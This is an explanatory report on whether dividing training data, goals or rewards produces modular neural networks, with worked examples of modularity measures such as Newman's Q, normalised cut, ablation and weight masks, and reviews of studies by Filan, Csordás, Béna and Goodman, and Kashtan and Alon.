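# Inducing modular structure in neural networks by dividing the training data or the reward

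## What a module is, and how training could produce one

A neural network is modular when it divides into parts that each do a separate job and depend little on one another. Engineers build most complicated things this way so that they can test, repair or replace one part without disturbing the rest. With a neural network, though, an engineer chooses the overall shape, and an automatic procedure then sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network does. The usual procedure depends only on the network's outputs, not on how its inside divides up. Researchers in biology, neuroscience and machine learning have asked whether dividing the training data, the goal or the reward would produce separate parts.

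### How a network learns

A network consists of simple units, or neurons, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. If θ stands for all the parameters, f(x; θ) for the output on input x, and y for the right answer, the loss is

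L(θ) = average over the examples of ℓ( f(x; θ), y ),

where ℓ might be the squared difference between output and answer. Gradient descent lowers L in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew (these slopes together form the gradient), and then moves every parameter slightly the other way. Most training uses a small batch of examples for each step, hence the name stochastic gradient descent.

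Reinforcement learning dispenses with right answers. An agent starts in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy so as to increase the total reward. Many methods also estimate an action value, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

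Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

### One task, three networks

Suppose a network receives an image of two handwritten digits side by side and must output their sum. A modular network for this task would contain two recognisers and an adder. Given a picture of a 3 and a 5, the first recogniser outputs 3, the second outputs 5, and the adder takes both and outputs 8.

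In a second network, the two middle units carry mixtures of the digits. If a is the left digit and b is the right, one unit computes u = a + 2b, the other computes v = 2a + b, and the last step computes (u + v)/3. For the same picture, u is 13, v is 11, and the output is again 8. Neither unit represents a single digit, and damage to either one disrupts the contribution of both digits. A third network could work like a table, with a hundred detectors, one for each possible pair of digits, each wired to that pair's sum. Nineteen of those detectors respond to pairs that include a 3, and each has to recognize the 3 separately.

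All three networks give the same output for every picture. The loss depends on the parameters only through f, so all three have the same loss, however many examples are added. Once the outputs are perfect, the gradient is zero in all three, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

The answers also give only partial information about the digits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts y + 1 different pairs for any sum y of 9 or less, so six pairs give the sum 5. A network that reads both digits jointly could mistake a 1 and a 4 for a 2 and a 3 without affecting its loss. The ambiguity disappears if a single recogniser reads each digit separately. Two 3s must add up to 6, so the recogniser has to produce 3 for a 3, and the other doubles determine the other digits in the same way. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based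 Models* (2026) describes the task, a standard benchmark in work that joins networks to logical rules, as provably free of such shortcuts when the data contain every combination. That work supplies the rule of addition in advance, but an ordinary network also has to learn to add, and nothing forces it to read the two digits separately.

Real networks can also produce the same output while differing internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started with a small network that draws a skull by computing each pixel from its coordinates. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each unit's activity across all pixels forms a picture, so they could compare the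 two networks' internal structure visually. The bred network came close to having one orderly function for each feature of the image. The trained network had what they call a fractured entangled representation, in which single concepts are split into redundant pieces, as in the table of a hundred detectors, and unrelated features change together, as with u and v.

The comparison is small, with one image per network, and Picbreeder's search changed the wiring and the type of each unit as well as the weights. It shows that networks with matching outputs can differ internally, but not that gradient descent always produces disorder, which Kumar and colleagues explicitly don't claim.

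If output error does not favour one interior over another, something else in training might. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a second term to the loss. An auxiliary network compresses and reconstructs the main network's internal activity, and the main network's loss rises with the reconstruction error. On images, this produced visibly more regular interiors. On a small arithmetic task, division modulo 97, the median network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps that an otherwise identical network needed. A regular interior is not necessarily modular, but the result shows that changing the training signal can move gradient descent towards a different kind of solution.

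### What counts as a module

Modularity has no agreed definition. *Modularity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Sun and Guyon (2023), quotes a remark that modularity is like artistic beauty, in that everyone accepts its importance but no one can define it precisely. The survey attributes this to the many properties people associate with the word (modules should be autonomous, specialised, reusable, replaceable and easy to combine), of which most authors use only one or two. Its own definition requires only that a thing can be broken down into sub-entities, so every layer of every network counts as a module. For this report, it is more useful to define a module narrowly, as a group of units or parameters that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network, and that together do an identifiable job.

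That sense combines two properties, and a network can have either without the other. Structural modularity is high when the network's connections form dense groups with few links between them. Functional modularity, or specialisation, is high when different parts of the network serve different sub-tasks, however those parts are connected. A sub-task is a piece of the task, such as reading the left digit, that the network can solve separately and then combine with other results.

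In *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, Béna (2026) tested whether modular wiring makes the parts of a network specialise. Each network had two halves of 25 neurons, and each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity, both odd or both even. In principle the halves need to exchange only one bit, the parity of a digit. Béna varied the share of possible links between the halves and measured how far each half dealt only with its own digit. Networks with fewer than about one in nine of these links count as very modular on the standard score for wiring, but their halves specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost all the links were gone. In further runs it also depended on how few neurons each half had and on whether the two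 digits varied independently. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that specialisation can't be inferred from modular wiring alone.

The reverse case occurs in large language models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and disrupted them. This is a form of ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what ability is lost. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Yet the neurons for the four domains are largely in the same middle and late layers. GPT-2, a much weaker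 model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a split between language and everything else.

Specialisation can also be present when no single neuron is specialised. For example, the digits can be recovered from the units u and v as a = (2v − u)/3 and b = (2u − v)/3. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for recoverable parts in networks trained on several cognitive tasks. They scored how cleanly an ablation could knock out one task and spare another, and vice versa. In one type of network, removing chosen neurons scored 0.00, while removing directions in the space of joint activity, after a suitable linear transformation, scored 0.47. A finding that a network is not modular may therefore depend on whether the researcher tested single neurons or directions in joint activity.

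### Where modules come from

A module's origin determines what it is evidence for. Emergent modules, like the four groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found, form without anyone specifying them. Built-in modules are separate parts that the architecture supplies. The main example is the mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The architecture does not determine what each expert learns to do, and some may learn nothing. Sun and Guyon describe a collapse in which the router keeps choosing the same few experts, so only those are trained and the others go unused. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also warns that separation in the architecture does not guarantee meaningful roles, and proposes making modules compete for inputs. Assigned modules have jobs that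 the trainer fixes with labels, for instance by marking certain examples as material for only one region of the network. Finding the intended ability in that region is expected, so researchers need to test whether the ability is confined to it.

Béna draws a similar grid. One axis separates the physical (wiring, energy, noise) from the functional (tasks, generalisation), and the other separates pressures an experimenter imposes from signatures the experimenter measures afterwards. The same quantity can be a pressure or a signature. Béna fixed the wiring in advance in the experiment with two halves, but measured it as an outcome in a later one. Much apparent disagreement about modularity comes from confusing pressures with signatures.

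### Five levers

Sun and Guyon wrote that it is unclear whether groups in the data lead to corresponding parts in the model. The two-digit task shows five ways a trainer might try to produce this correspondence.

The first is to vary the goal, for example by training on a + b for a while, then on 2a + 3b, then on some other combination. The modular network keeps its recognisers and changes two numbers in its adder, while the table has to revise 99 of its 100 entries. But the network with u and v has to change only the weight on u, which turns (u + v)/3 into (4u + v)/3. The argument therefore favours networks from which the digits can be recovered, but not specifically those with a separate group of neurons for each digit.

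A trainer can also select the data. If the left digit is usually the same as the right, a network can learn much about one from the other and has less need to process them separately. Béna found that strong dependence between the digits prevented specialisation. The trainer can instead keep the data and present them in a deliberate order, called a curriculum, such as single digits beside a blank space first and pairs later.

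Splitting the reward requires reinforcement learning, so the task has to become a game in which an agent earns one point for naming the left digit and one for naming the right. The action value Q is an expected sum of rewards, so for a fixed policy it splits exactly into Q = Q₁ + Q₂, with one term for each kind of point. A separate learner can estimate each term.

The most direct method is to choose which parameters each example updates. For example, when only the left digit changes from one picture to the next, the trainer applies the gradient to one half of the network and blocks it from the other. The trainer thus assigns the modules, whereas with the first three methods the division emerges during training.

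### Why separate parts would be useful

Much of the interest in modules comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A researcher can study, test or remove a part with one job separately. Checking the two recognisers takes examples of ten digits for each, while checking the table takes examples of a hundred pairs. With six digits in the picture, there are sixty cases to check for the recognisers and a million for the table. Deleting the left recogniser does not affect how the network reads the right digit, while deleting u damages the reading of both. Modularity also matters for model editing, which means repairing one learned behaviour without harming the rest. Sun and Guyon consider this impossible when the task cannot be divided into separate sub-tasks. Experiments are needed to show whether modules make networks easier to understand in practice.

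For AI safety, the most interesting part of a network would be the one that holds an agent's goal. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects posts by a team that studied modularity at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, mentored by John Wentworth. The team asked whether training could lead an agent to keep its goal in a separate part that researchers could find and inspect. They sketched an experiment in which an agent's objective keeps changing in a small two-dimensional world, but every objective requires the same navigation skills. The network might then handle navigation in one part and represent the objective in another.

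They also imagined that researchers could locate the goal while the system was still weak and easy to correct, freeze the parameters that hold it, and train the rest to much greater ability. The team offered this as an illustration and doubted that it would work. Later training would have to keep using the frozen part, but it might instead form a new goal elsewhere in the network.

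## How modularity is measured

Researchers have to score the trained networks to find out whether any of the five levers works. Some scores use only the wiring. Others depend on what the parts of a network do, which researchers test by deleting the parts, reading information out of them or searching for the weights that a sub-task needs. Scores often disagree, even when they are of the same kind.

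### Newman's Q

The usual score for wiring, Q, comes from the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan, who devised it for social and biological networks. It applies to a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some of them, once someone has divided the nodes into groups. *An overlapping module identification method in protein-protein interaction networks* gives the formula as

Q = Σᵣ ( eᵣᵣ − aᵣ² ),

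where eᵣᵣ is the fraction of all edges that lie inside group r, and aᵣ is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to nodes in group r. If the edges fell at random, an edge would have both ends in group r with probability aᵣ². Q is therefore the fraction of edges inside groups minus the fraction that chance would put there.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has seven edges, three in each triangle, and each triangle has half of the fourteen edge ends. So

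Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357.

With three joining edges instead of one, the graph has nine edges and Q falls to 2 × (3/9 − 1/4) = 0.167. With no joining edges, Q is 0.5, the maximum for two groups of equal size. For g equal groups, the maximum is 1 − 1/g.

Nobody knows the groups of a trained network in advance, so a program searches for the division with the highest Q. The search will also find groups where there are none. For example, a ring of twelve nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, has no distinct groups, but cutting it into three arcs of four leaves nine of the twelve edges inside an arc. This gives Q = 9/12 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.417, which is higher than the Q of the two triangles. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* notes that even random graphs can have a high optimised Q, and that locally dense patches are more likely to occur when edges are few. A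 training method that removes connections may therefore raise Q simply by making the network sparser.

Q also adds up over modules and so grows with the size of the network. To compare bacterial networks of different sizes, *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* uses a normalised version that Kashtan and colleagues introduced:

Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

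Q_rand is the average score of randomly rewired graphs, and Q_max is the highest score a comparable graph could reach. If Q_rand is 0.30 and Q_max is 0.50, a network with a Q of 0.35 has a Qm of only 0.25.

### From network to graph

Researchers have to turn a neural network into a graph before they can compute Q. The simplest way is to treat each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. This discards the weights' signs and the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their summed inputs.

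Measuring connection strength by the weights can overstate how much one part of a network affects another. Suppose a unit in one part sends its value x to two units in another part, each through a weight of 5, and a later unit in that part subtracts one's output from the other's. The two connections add 10 to the measured strength between the parts, but their effects cancel for every x, so no signal gets through. Similarly, a large negative bias can keep a unit inactive on every input, while the weights leading into it still count in full.

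Researchers can instead link units that behave alike. They might compare units by the correlation between their activity across the data, or by derivatives, which give the change in the output when a unit's activity changes slightly. These measures group units differently even in the small network that adds two digits. Suppose the two recognisers output a and b, and the digits are independent. Then a and b are uncorrelated, so a graph of correlations separates the recognisers. But raising either a or b by one raises the sum by one, so a graph that links units with similar effects on the output puts the recognisers in the same module.

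In the mixed network, the units u = a + 2b and v = 2a + b have a correlation of 0.8, and they again have identical effects on the output. Correlation therefore distinguishes the modular adder from the mixed one, but the derivatives of the output do not.

### Are trained networks more clustered than chance?

The best-known test of ordinary trained networks uses weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, scored each division of a network into k groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

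n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all edge ends in the group. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. The two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286 when one edge joins them and 3/9 + 3/9 = 0.667 when three edges do. If a group is picked at random, and then one of its edge ends is picked in proportion to strength, n-cut/k is the probability that the edge leads out of the group. When the groups have equal volume, Q = 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k, so for a given number of groups the two scores rank such divisions in the same order.

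Filan and colleagues divided each network into twelve clusters and recorded its n-cut. They then shuffled the weights within every layer, clustered the shuffled network the same way, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling moves the weights without changing their values, so any consistent difference in n-cut must come from their arrangement.

The researchers trained their basic networks, which had four hidden layers of 256 units, to classify handwritten digits and then pruned 90% of the weights. The average n-cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled versions, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. Training with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, widened the gap to 8.35 against 9.25. Such differences would almost never arise by chance, but they are small. Dividing the n-cut by twelve gives the share of connection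 strength that crossed cluster boundaries, which was about 74% in the trained networks, or 70% with dropout, compared with 77% in the shuffled ones.

Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers trained by other researchers, and each was more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. But after pruning, none of their own small convolutional networks was more clustered than all of its shuffles. Fully connected networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, then pruned, were far less clustered than their shuffles. When the researchers divided networks into two clusters instead of twelve, none of 40 pruned networks was clearly more clustered than its shuffles. A penalty on squared weights sometimes gave an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks.

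The team also found clustering in networks trained on data with no sub-tasks, which consisted of images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not memorise the labels and were no more clustered than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than any of their shuffles, by about as much as networks trained on real images. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning of any kind, and in this case the clusters can hardly correspond to sub-tasks.

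One of their experiments closely resembles the task of adding two digits. The networks received two narrowed digits side by side and had to give the sum modulo 10. Comparison networks received two examples of the same digit and had to name it. After pruning, the adding networks had an n-cut of 8.46 against 9.18 for their shuffles, and the comparison networks had 8.92 against 9.04. This is the expected result if the two digits encouraged separate processing. With pictures of clothing, however, the adding networks had a higher n-cut than the comparison networks (8.64 against 8.45), although their n-cut was still slightly further below that of their shuffles than the comparison networks' was. Mixing two unrelated kinds of image, digits and vertical lines to be counted, did not make networks more clustered than using lines alone.

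The n-cut is easy to change directly. In another test, the researchers randomly assigned hidden neurons to ten groups and weakened the connections between groups before training. After training and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled networks, with no loss of accuracy. The n-cut does not measure whether these initially random groups came to perform separate functions.

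According to a second-hand report that gives no numbers, Filan later said the team had repeated the experiments with a different measure of modularity and found no more modularity than chance would produce. Still, the original results varied so much with the number of clusters and the form of training that this report is a reason not to treat modular wiring as an established property of trained networks.

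### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much measured modularity depends on the choice of graph. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, varying the dropout and the weight penalties, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. For every pair of units in a hidden layer, they computed four kinds of similarity, each with and without normalisation. They then looked for the groups of units that gave the highest Q.

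Two of the four are upstream measures, which depend on how the inputs drive the units. One is the covariance of the units' activity across images, and the other compares their sensitivity to small changes in the pixels. The other two are downstream measures, which depend on how the units affect the rest of the network. One compares their effects on the last layer. The other is the second derivative ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ of the loss L, which is large when the effect of changing one unit's activity, hᵢ, depends strongly on the other's activity, hⱼ.

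Measures within each family mostly grouped units in the same way, but upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. Both can be right, as in the adder, whose recognisers have different inputs but the same effect. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the agreement among upstream measures came only from training.

Dropout raised Q more than any other change Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups barely changed, but the units within a group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout removed. The researchers acknowledge that this has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense, and suggest that it may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clustered.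 If so, Filan and colleagues' strongest results for fully connected networks partly reflect redundancy.

Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. Mutual information covers any statistical dependence between two parts B and C:

I(B; C) = Σ p(b, c) log₂ [ p(b, c) / ( p(b) p(c) ) ].

Mutual information is the number of bits that the state of one part reveals about the state of the other. It can be high even when the parts don't communicate. Suppose two recognisers each identify the digit in a separate picture, both pictures always show the same digit, and all ten digits are equally common. If the recognisers are perfect, they have log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of mutual information even with no connection between them, because their inputs match. To rule this out, a researcher can replace the left recogniser's activity with its activity from another picture and see whether the right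 recogniser's activity changes.

Mutual information can also serve as a training target. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks, in which units feed back on one another over time, trained so that two groups of units share as little information as possible. The groups specialised in function before their wiring separated, so a score for wiring would have missed the early stage of the change. On a memory task with two independent channels, networks trained without this target developed units that mixed the two channels.

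### Testing what a part does

Functional measures identify which part of the network serves a given sub-task. An ablation usually sets one part's activity to zero or to its average. In a network that reads two digits, the evidence is strongest when damaging one part harms only its reading of the left digit and damaging another harms only its reading of the right, the pattern that Saha and colleagues scored. Backups weaken the test, because deleting one of two copies has no visible effect if either is enough, and dropout tends to produce such copies. Deletion can also exaggerate a part's importance, because the rest of the network then receives activity unlike any it received in training.

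Another method leaves the network intact. The researcher holds the left digit fixed, varies the right one, and correlates the part's states across the pictures. If the states stay almost the same, the part responds mainly to the left digit. This shows what influences the part, but the rest of the network may not use those states.

Retraining measures what information a part contains. The researcher freezes the network and trains a new output layer to name the left digit from the activity of one part alone, then repeats this for the right digit. However, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that a new output layer could recognise digits very well even from a recurrent network with random, untrained weights, because the network's state still contained so much of the original picture. They therefore added a layer of only five neurons between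 each part and its output. Five neurons can convey which digit it is but little else about the picture, so good performance depends on the part having already done some of the work of recognising the digit.

Mixtures of experts also need scores that measure collapse and how specialised each expert is, as well as tests that run only a subset of the experts. Where trainers assign the modules, they also retrain the network after an ablation to see how easily the lost ability returns.

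### Finding the weights that a sub-task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among individual weights. Two computations can use the same unit and still depend on different weights.

Their method trains a network on the whole task, freezes its weights, and gives each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. At every step it uses these probabilities to draw a random mask of ones and zeros, multiplies the weights by the mask, and runs the masked network on examples of only one sub-task. Gradient descent raises the probabilities of weights that the sub-task needs, while a penalty pushes all the probabilities down. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. The researchers can also invert the mask to delete those weights and test what the network can still do.

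Suppose that one sub-task's mask selects 300 weights, another's selects 100, and 80 belong to both. The shared weights are 80/320 = 25% of all those in use, but 80% of the smaller set. Csordás and colleagues report both figures because a small module inside a large one would give a low value on the first and a high value on the second.

The study tested for two properties that a good modular design should have: different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights wherever the same function recurs (reuse). To test for specialisation, networks were trained to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. How separate the operations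 were depended on the type of network. With the mask for one operation in place, an ordinary layered network tended to perform that operation even when instructed to perform the other. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers when asked for the other operation, which suggests a more entangled solution.

To test reuse, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A single adder could do both sums, but the networks learned addition separately for each pair. In the recurrent network, the mask for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the second, which is chance level. The inverted mask gave 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The layered network separated the sums less cleanly, and its inverted mask gave 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second.

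Sharing thus depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what the network did with them. If the same holds for pictures, a network given images of two digits side by side will probably learn two recognisers, and so lose the protection that a single shared recogniser gives against confusing digits. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must route data to the shared module and transform it, and routing tends to change the data from the format the module needs.

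They found similar problems on a benchmark where networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They first trained networks on every kind of command, then trained masks on data where "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did poorly when "jump" appeared in combinations, and in a recurrent network the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for that action. The original network evidently used some weights only for particular combinations instead of applying one rule throughout. Image classifiers also had weights that served a single class. Without the weights for airplanes, a network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

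Béna and Goodman point out that a search for masks can turn up sub-networks that perform well even among random weights, so the search may create some of the ability it seems to find. They checked that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. Inverted masks give a clear result only when the two sub-tasks use entirely separate weights.

### How much separation specialisation needs

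Béna's parity experiment with the two halves of a network goes back to joint work with Dan Goodman. Its great advantage is that the experimenters set the structural modularity themselves. Every neuron connects to all the others in its half, and a fraction p of the possible links between the halves exists in each direction. The share of connections inside the halves is then 1/(1 + p), and chance would give one half, so

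Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

In the 2021 version, each half had 100 neurons, which allows 10,000 links in each direction between the halves. Keeping about 1,100 in each direction gives a Q of 0.4, where the maximum is 0.5.

Béna and Goodman compared three measures of specialisation: retraining behind the layer of five neurons, the share of a sub-task's mask that fell in each half, and correlation. The retraining and correlation measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the links left. The mask measure rose gradually from the start but stayed low until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, roughly that of two triangles joined by a single edge, all three measures showed little or no specialisation.

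*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used halves of 25 neurons, and ablation instead of masks. The researchers rescaled each result so that chance became 0 and perfect performance 1, then subtracted a half's score on one digit from its score on the other. If one half allows 100% accuracy on the left digit and 55% on the right, where chance is 10%, the rescaled scores are 1 and 0.5 and the difference is 0.5. The network's specialisation is the distance between the two halves' differences, divided by 2, so it reaches 1 only if the halves specialise completely in opposite digits. All three measures showed the same late, sharp rise.

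The 2025 work then varied the data, the resources and the architecture. The halves did not specialise when the digits depended strongly on each other. They specialised more when they received letters from two different sets, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other. Limiting resources also encouraged specialisation, but the resource that mattered most depended on the inputs. When each half saw only its own digit, it was the number of links between the halves. When both halves saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on size, appearing when a half had too few neurons to recognise both digits alone. Even extreme separation in the wiring therefore reliably produces specialisation only if the inputs are also separate.

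The output arrangement also affected specialisation. A shared output layer encouraged it, as did a narrow layer before the shared output. When each half had its own output and the network used the more confident one, a single half often came to determine the answer and learned to recognise both digits, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a division of labour, but it counts as a lack of specialisation under their score. The score also gives a difference of zero both to a half that recognises both digits perfectly and to one that recognises neither.

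The measurements also changed during processing, which a single measurement at the end would miss. When the halves had many links between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy pictures, the halves had new information to exchange at each moment, and specialisation kept falling. If one digit appeared before the other, the half whose digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the visible one.

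The researchers looked for specialisation only in the two halves they had built, so they would have missed a specialised group spread across both. The threshold of 0.49 is also specific to this design, in which the halves need to share only one bit, and may not apply to others.

Each measure misses different things, so a claim that training has produced modules is more convincing when both a wiring score and a test of function support it.

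| Measure | Detects | Misses | Can be fooled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q or Qm on weights | Dense groups of connections | What the groups do; signs and biases | Two strong connections that cancel; for raw Q, sparse wiring |
| Normalised cut compared with shuffles | Groups more separate than the same weights would form at random | What the groups do | Tiny detached groups; the chosen number of clusters |
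| Q on upstream similarity | Units that respond to inputs in similar ways | What the units do to the output | Near-copies produced by dropout |
| Q on downstream similarity | Units with similar effects on the output or loss | Differences in what drives the units | Structure present before training |
| Mutual information | Any statistical dependence between parts | Whether a signal passes between them | Copied or correlated inputs |
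| Ablation | Abilities that depend on a part | Abilities that have a backup | Side effects of activity unlike that in training |
| Learned weight masks | Weights that suffice for a sub-task | Other sets of weights that would also suffice | Sub-networks that work even among random weights |
| Correlation with a sub-task variable | Which variable changes a part's activity | Whether the network uses that activity | Sub-tasks that vary together |
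| Retraining from one part | Information available in the part | Whether the network uses that information | Details of the input that survive even in untrained networks |

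## Switching between goals that share sub-tasks

Much of the early work on modularity used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. A program creates a population of random networks and scores each one on a task. It makes the most copies of the networks with the highest scores, or fitness, and slightly changes the copies' connections at random. After thousands of generations the networks usually perform well, but their wiring is tangled. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones and are usually fitter. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is almost always some new link between the modules that raises fitness.

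Most simulations keep the goal fixed, whereas organisms live in changing environments and are much more modular than the networks these simulations produce. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon therefore tried modularly varying goals, switching during training between goals that combine the same sub-tasks in different ways.

### Logic circuits and an eight-pixel retina

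One of their experiments evolved circuits of NAND gates, simple components that output "false" only when both inputs are true. The circuit had four inputs and had to compute

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z),

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Under this fixed goal, evolution typically produced compact circuits with no distinct parts, such as one with 10 gates. In other runs the goal changed every 20 generations, with OR replacing the AND in the middle and then AND returning. Both goals need the same two XORs. These runs typically produced slightly larger circuits, such as one with 11 gates, that had three modules. Two of the modules each computed an XOR, and the third combined the results with AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

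The other experiment used small neural networks that received a picture four pixels wide and two pixels high, which the researchers called a retina. Certain patterns in the left half count as a left object, and certain patterns in the right half as a right object. The goal alternated between "L and R", where the network must report whether both objects are present, and "L or R", where one is enough. Networks that evolved under "L and R" alone were not modular by the Qm score. With alternating goals, the networks developed one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined their answers. When the goal switched, only the final part had to change. Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated switching moves the population to a region of possible networks where good solutions to both goals lie close together, and that the networks in this region are modular.

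Switching between goals produces modules only if the goals are related. The 2012 review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* notes that random changes of goal did not produce modules, and that modularity declined once the goals stopped varying.

Switching also made evolution faster. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Noor and Alon counted the generations that a random population needed to reach a perfect solution. They defined the speed-up as the median under a fixed goal, T, divided by the median under switching goals. For logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as T to the power 0.7, so if one goal takes 100 times as long to reach as another when each is fixed, switching gives it a speed-up about 25 times as large. The proposed reason is that populations get stuck at local maxima, where no small mutation helps, and a change of goal moves them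 on. But switching slowed evolution in the NK model, an artificial landscape in which the effect of each gene depends on several others.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The 2009 study by Kashtan and colleagues replaced the simulations with a model that can be solved exactly. Its simplest version is a network with two inputs, two outputs and no hidden units. One goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), and the other is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Let p and q be the weights that connect the two inputs to the first output. Their contribution to fitness is

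F₁ = −(p + q − 1)² − ε(p² + q²) under the first goal, and

F₂ = −(p − q − 1)² − ε(p² + q²) under the other.

The first term penalises a wrong output. The second is a small cost on large weights, with ε much less than 1.

Under the first goal alone, any weights with p + q = 1 give the right output. Of these, p = q = ½ has the smallest sum of squares, but it mixes the two inputs. The modular choice, p = 1 and q = 0, has twice that sum. Under the other goal, the best weights are ½ and −½, which also mix the inputs. Only p = 1 and q = 0 satisfy both goals. The same reasoning gives weights of 0 and 1 for the second output, so a network that has to meet both goals ends up with two separate connections.

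Kashtan and colleagues let the weights climb the fitness slope, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative of the fitness. Under the first goal alone, the error shrinks at a rate of 2(2 + ε), but movement along the line p + q = 1 towards the cheapest solution has a rate of only 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the rates are 4.02 and 0.02. If the goals alternate very quickly, the weights follow the average of F₁ and F₂, which is

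−(p − 1)² − q² − ε(p² + q²).

Both weights now settle at a rate of 2(1 + ε) = 2.02, about 100 times as fast as the slow movement under the fixed goal. Kashtan and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in larger linear networks if the goals together determine a single solution.

This speed-up differs from the one in the 2007 simulations. Under a fixed goal, the model reaches a correct output almost immediately, then takes much longer to reach the correct solution with the lowest penalty. Kashtan and colleagues compare this slow stage to the plateaus on which evolving populations linger, but the model has none of the local maxima found in the simulations.

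Switching may also be unnecessary for a linear network, because it can satisfy both goals at once. Training on both examples together would give the same weights. The paper acknowledges this limitation. The retina network cannot satisfy both goals at once, because a picture with only a left object requires "no" under one goal and "yes" under the other.

Switching favours solutions that work for all the goals, or nearly do, and these are modular only if the goals are chosen well. In special cases, two goals in the model share a solution that is not modular, and switching leads to it just as quickly. Two random goals usually share no solution, and the network ends up poor at both. If the goals have slightly different modular solutions, the network becomes modular and then moves back and forth between those solutions. Each goal must last long enough for the network to adapt, but not so long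 that the network drifts into a mixed solution.

### Does faster adaptation favour modules?

For larger networks, the usual argument is that switching goals selects modular networks because they adapt faster, and so perform better, after each switch. When the goals share sub-tasks, a modular network has to change only one part, and searching the parameters of one part is faster than searching all of them.

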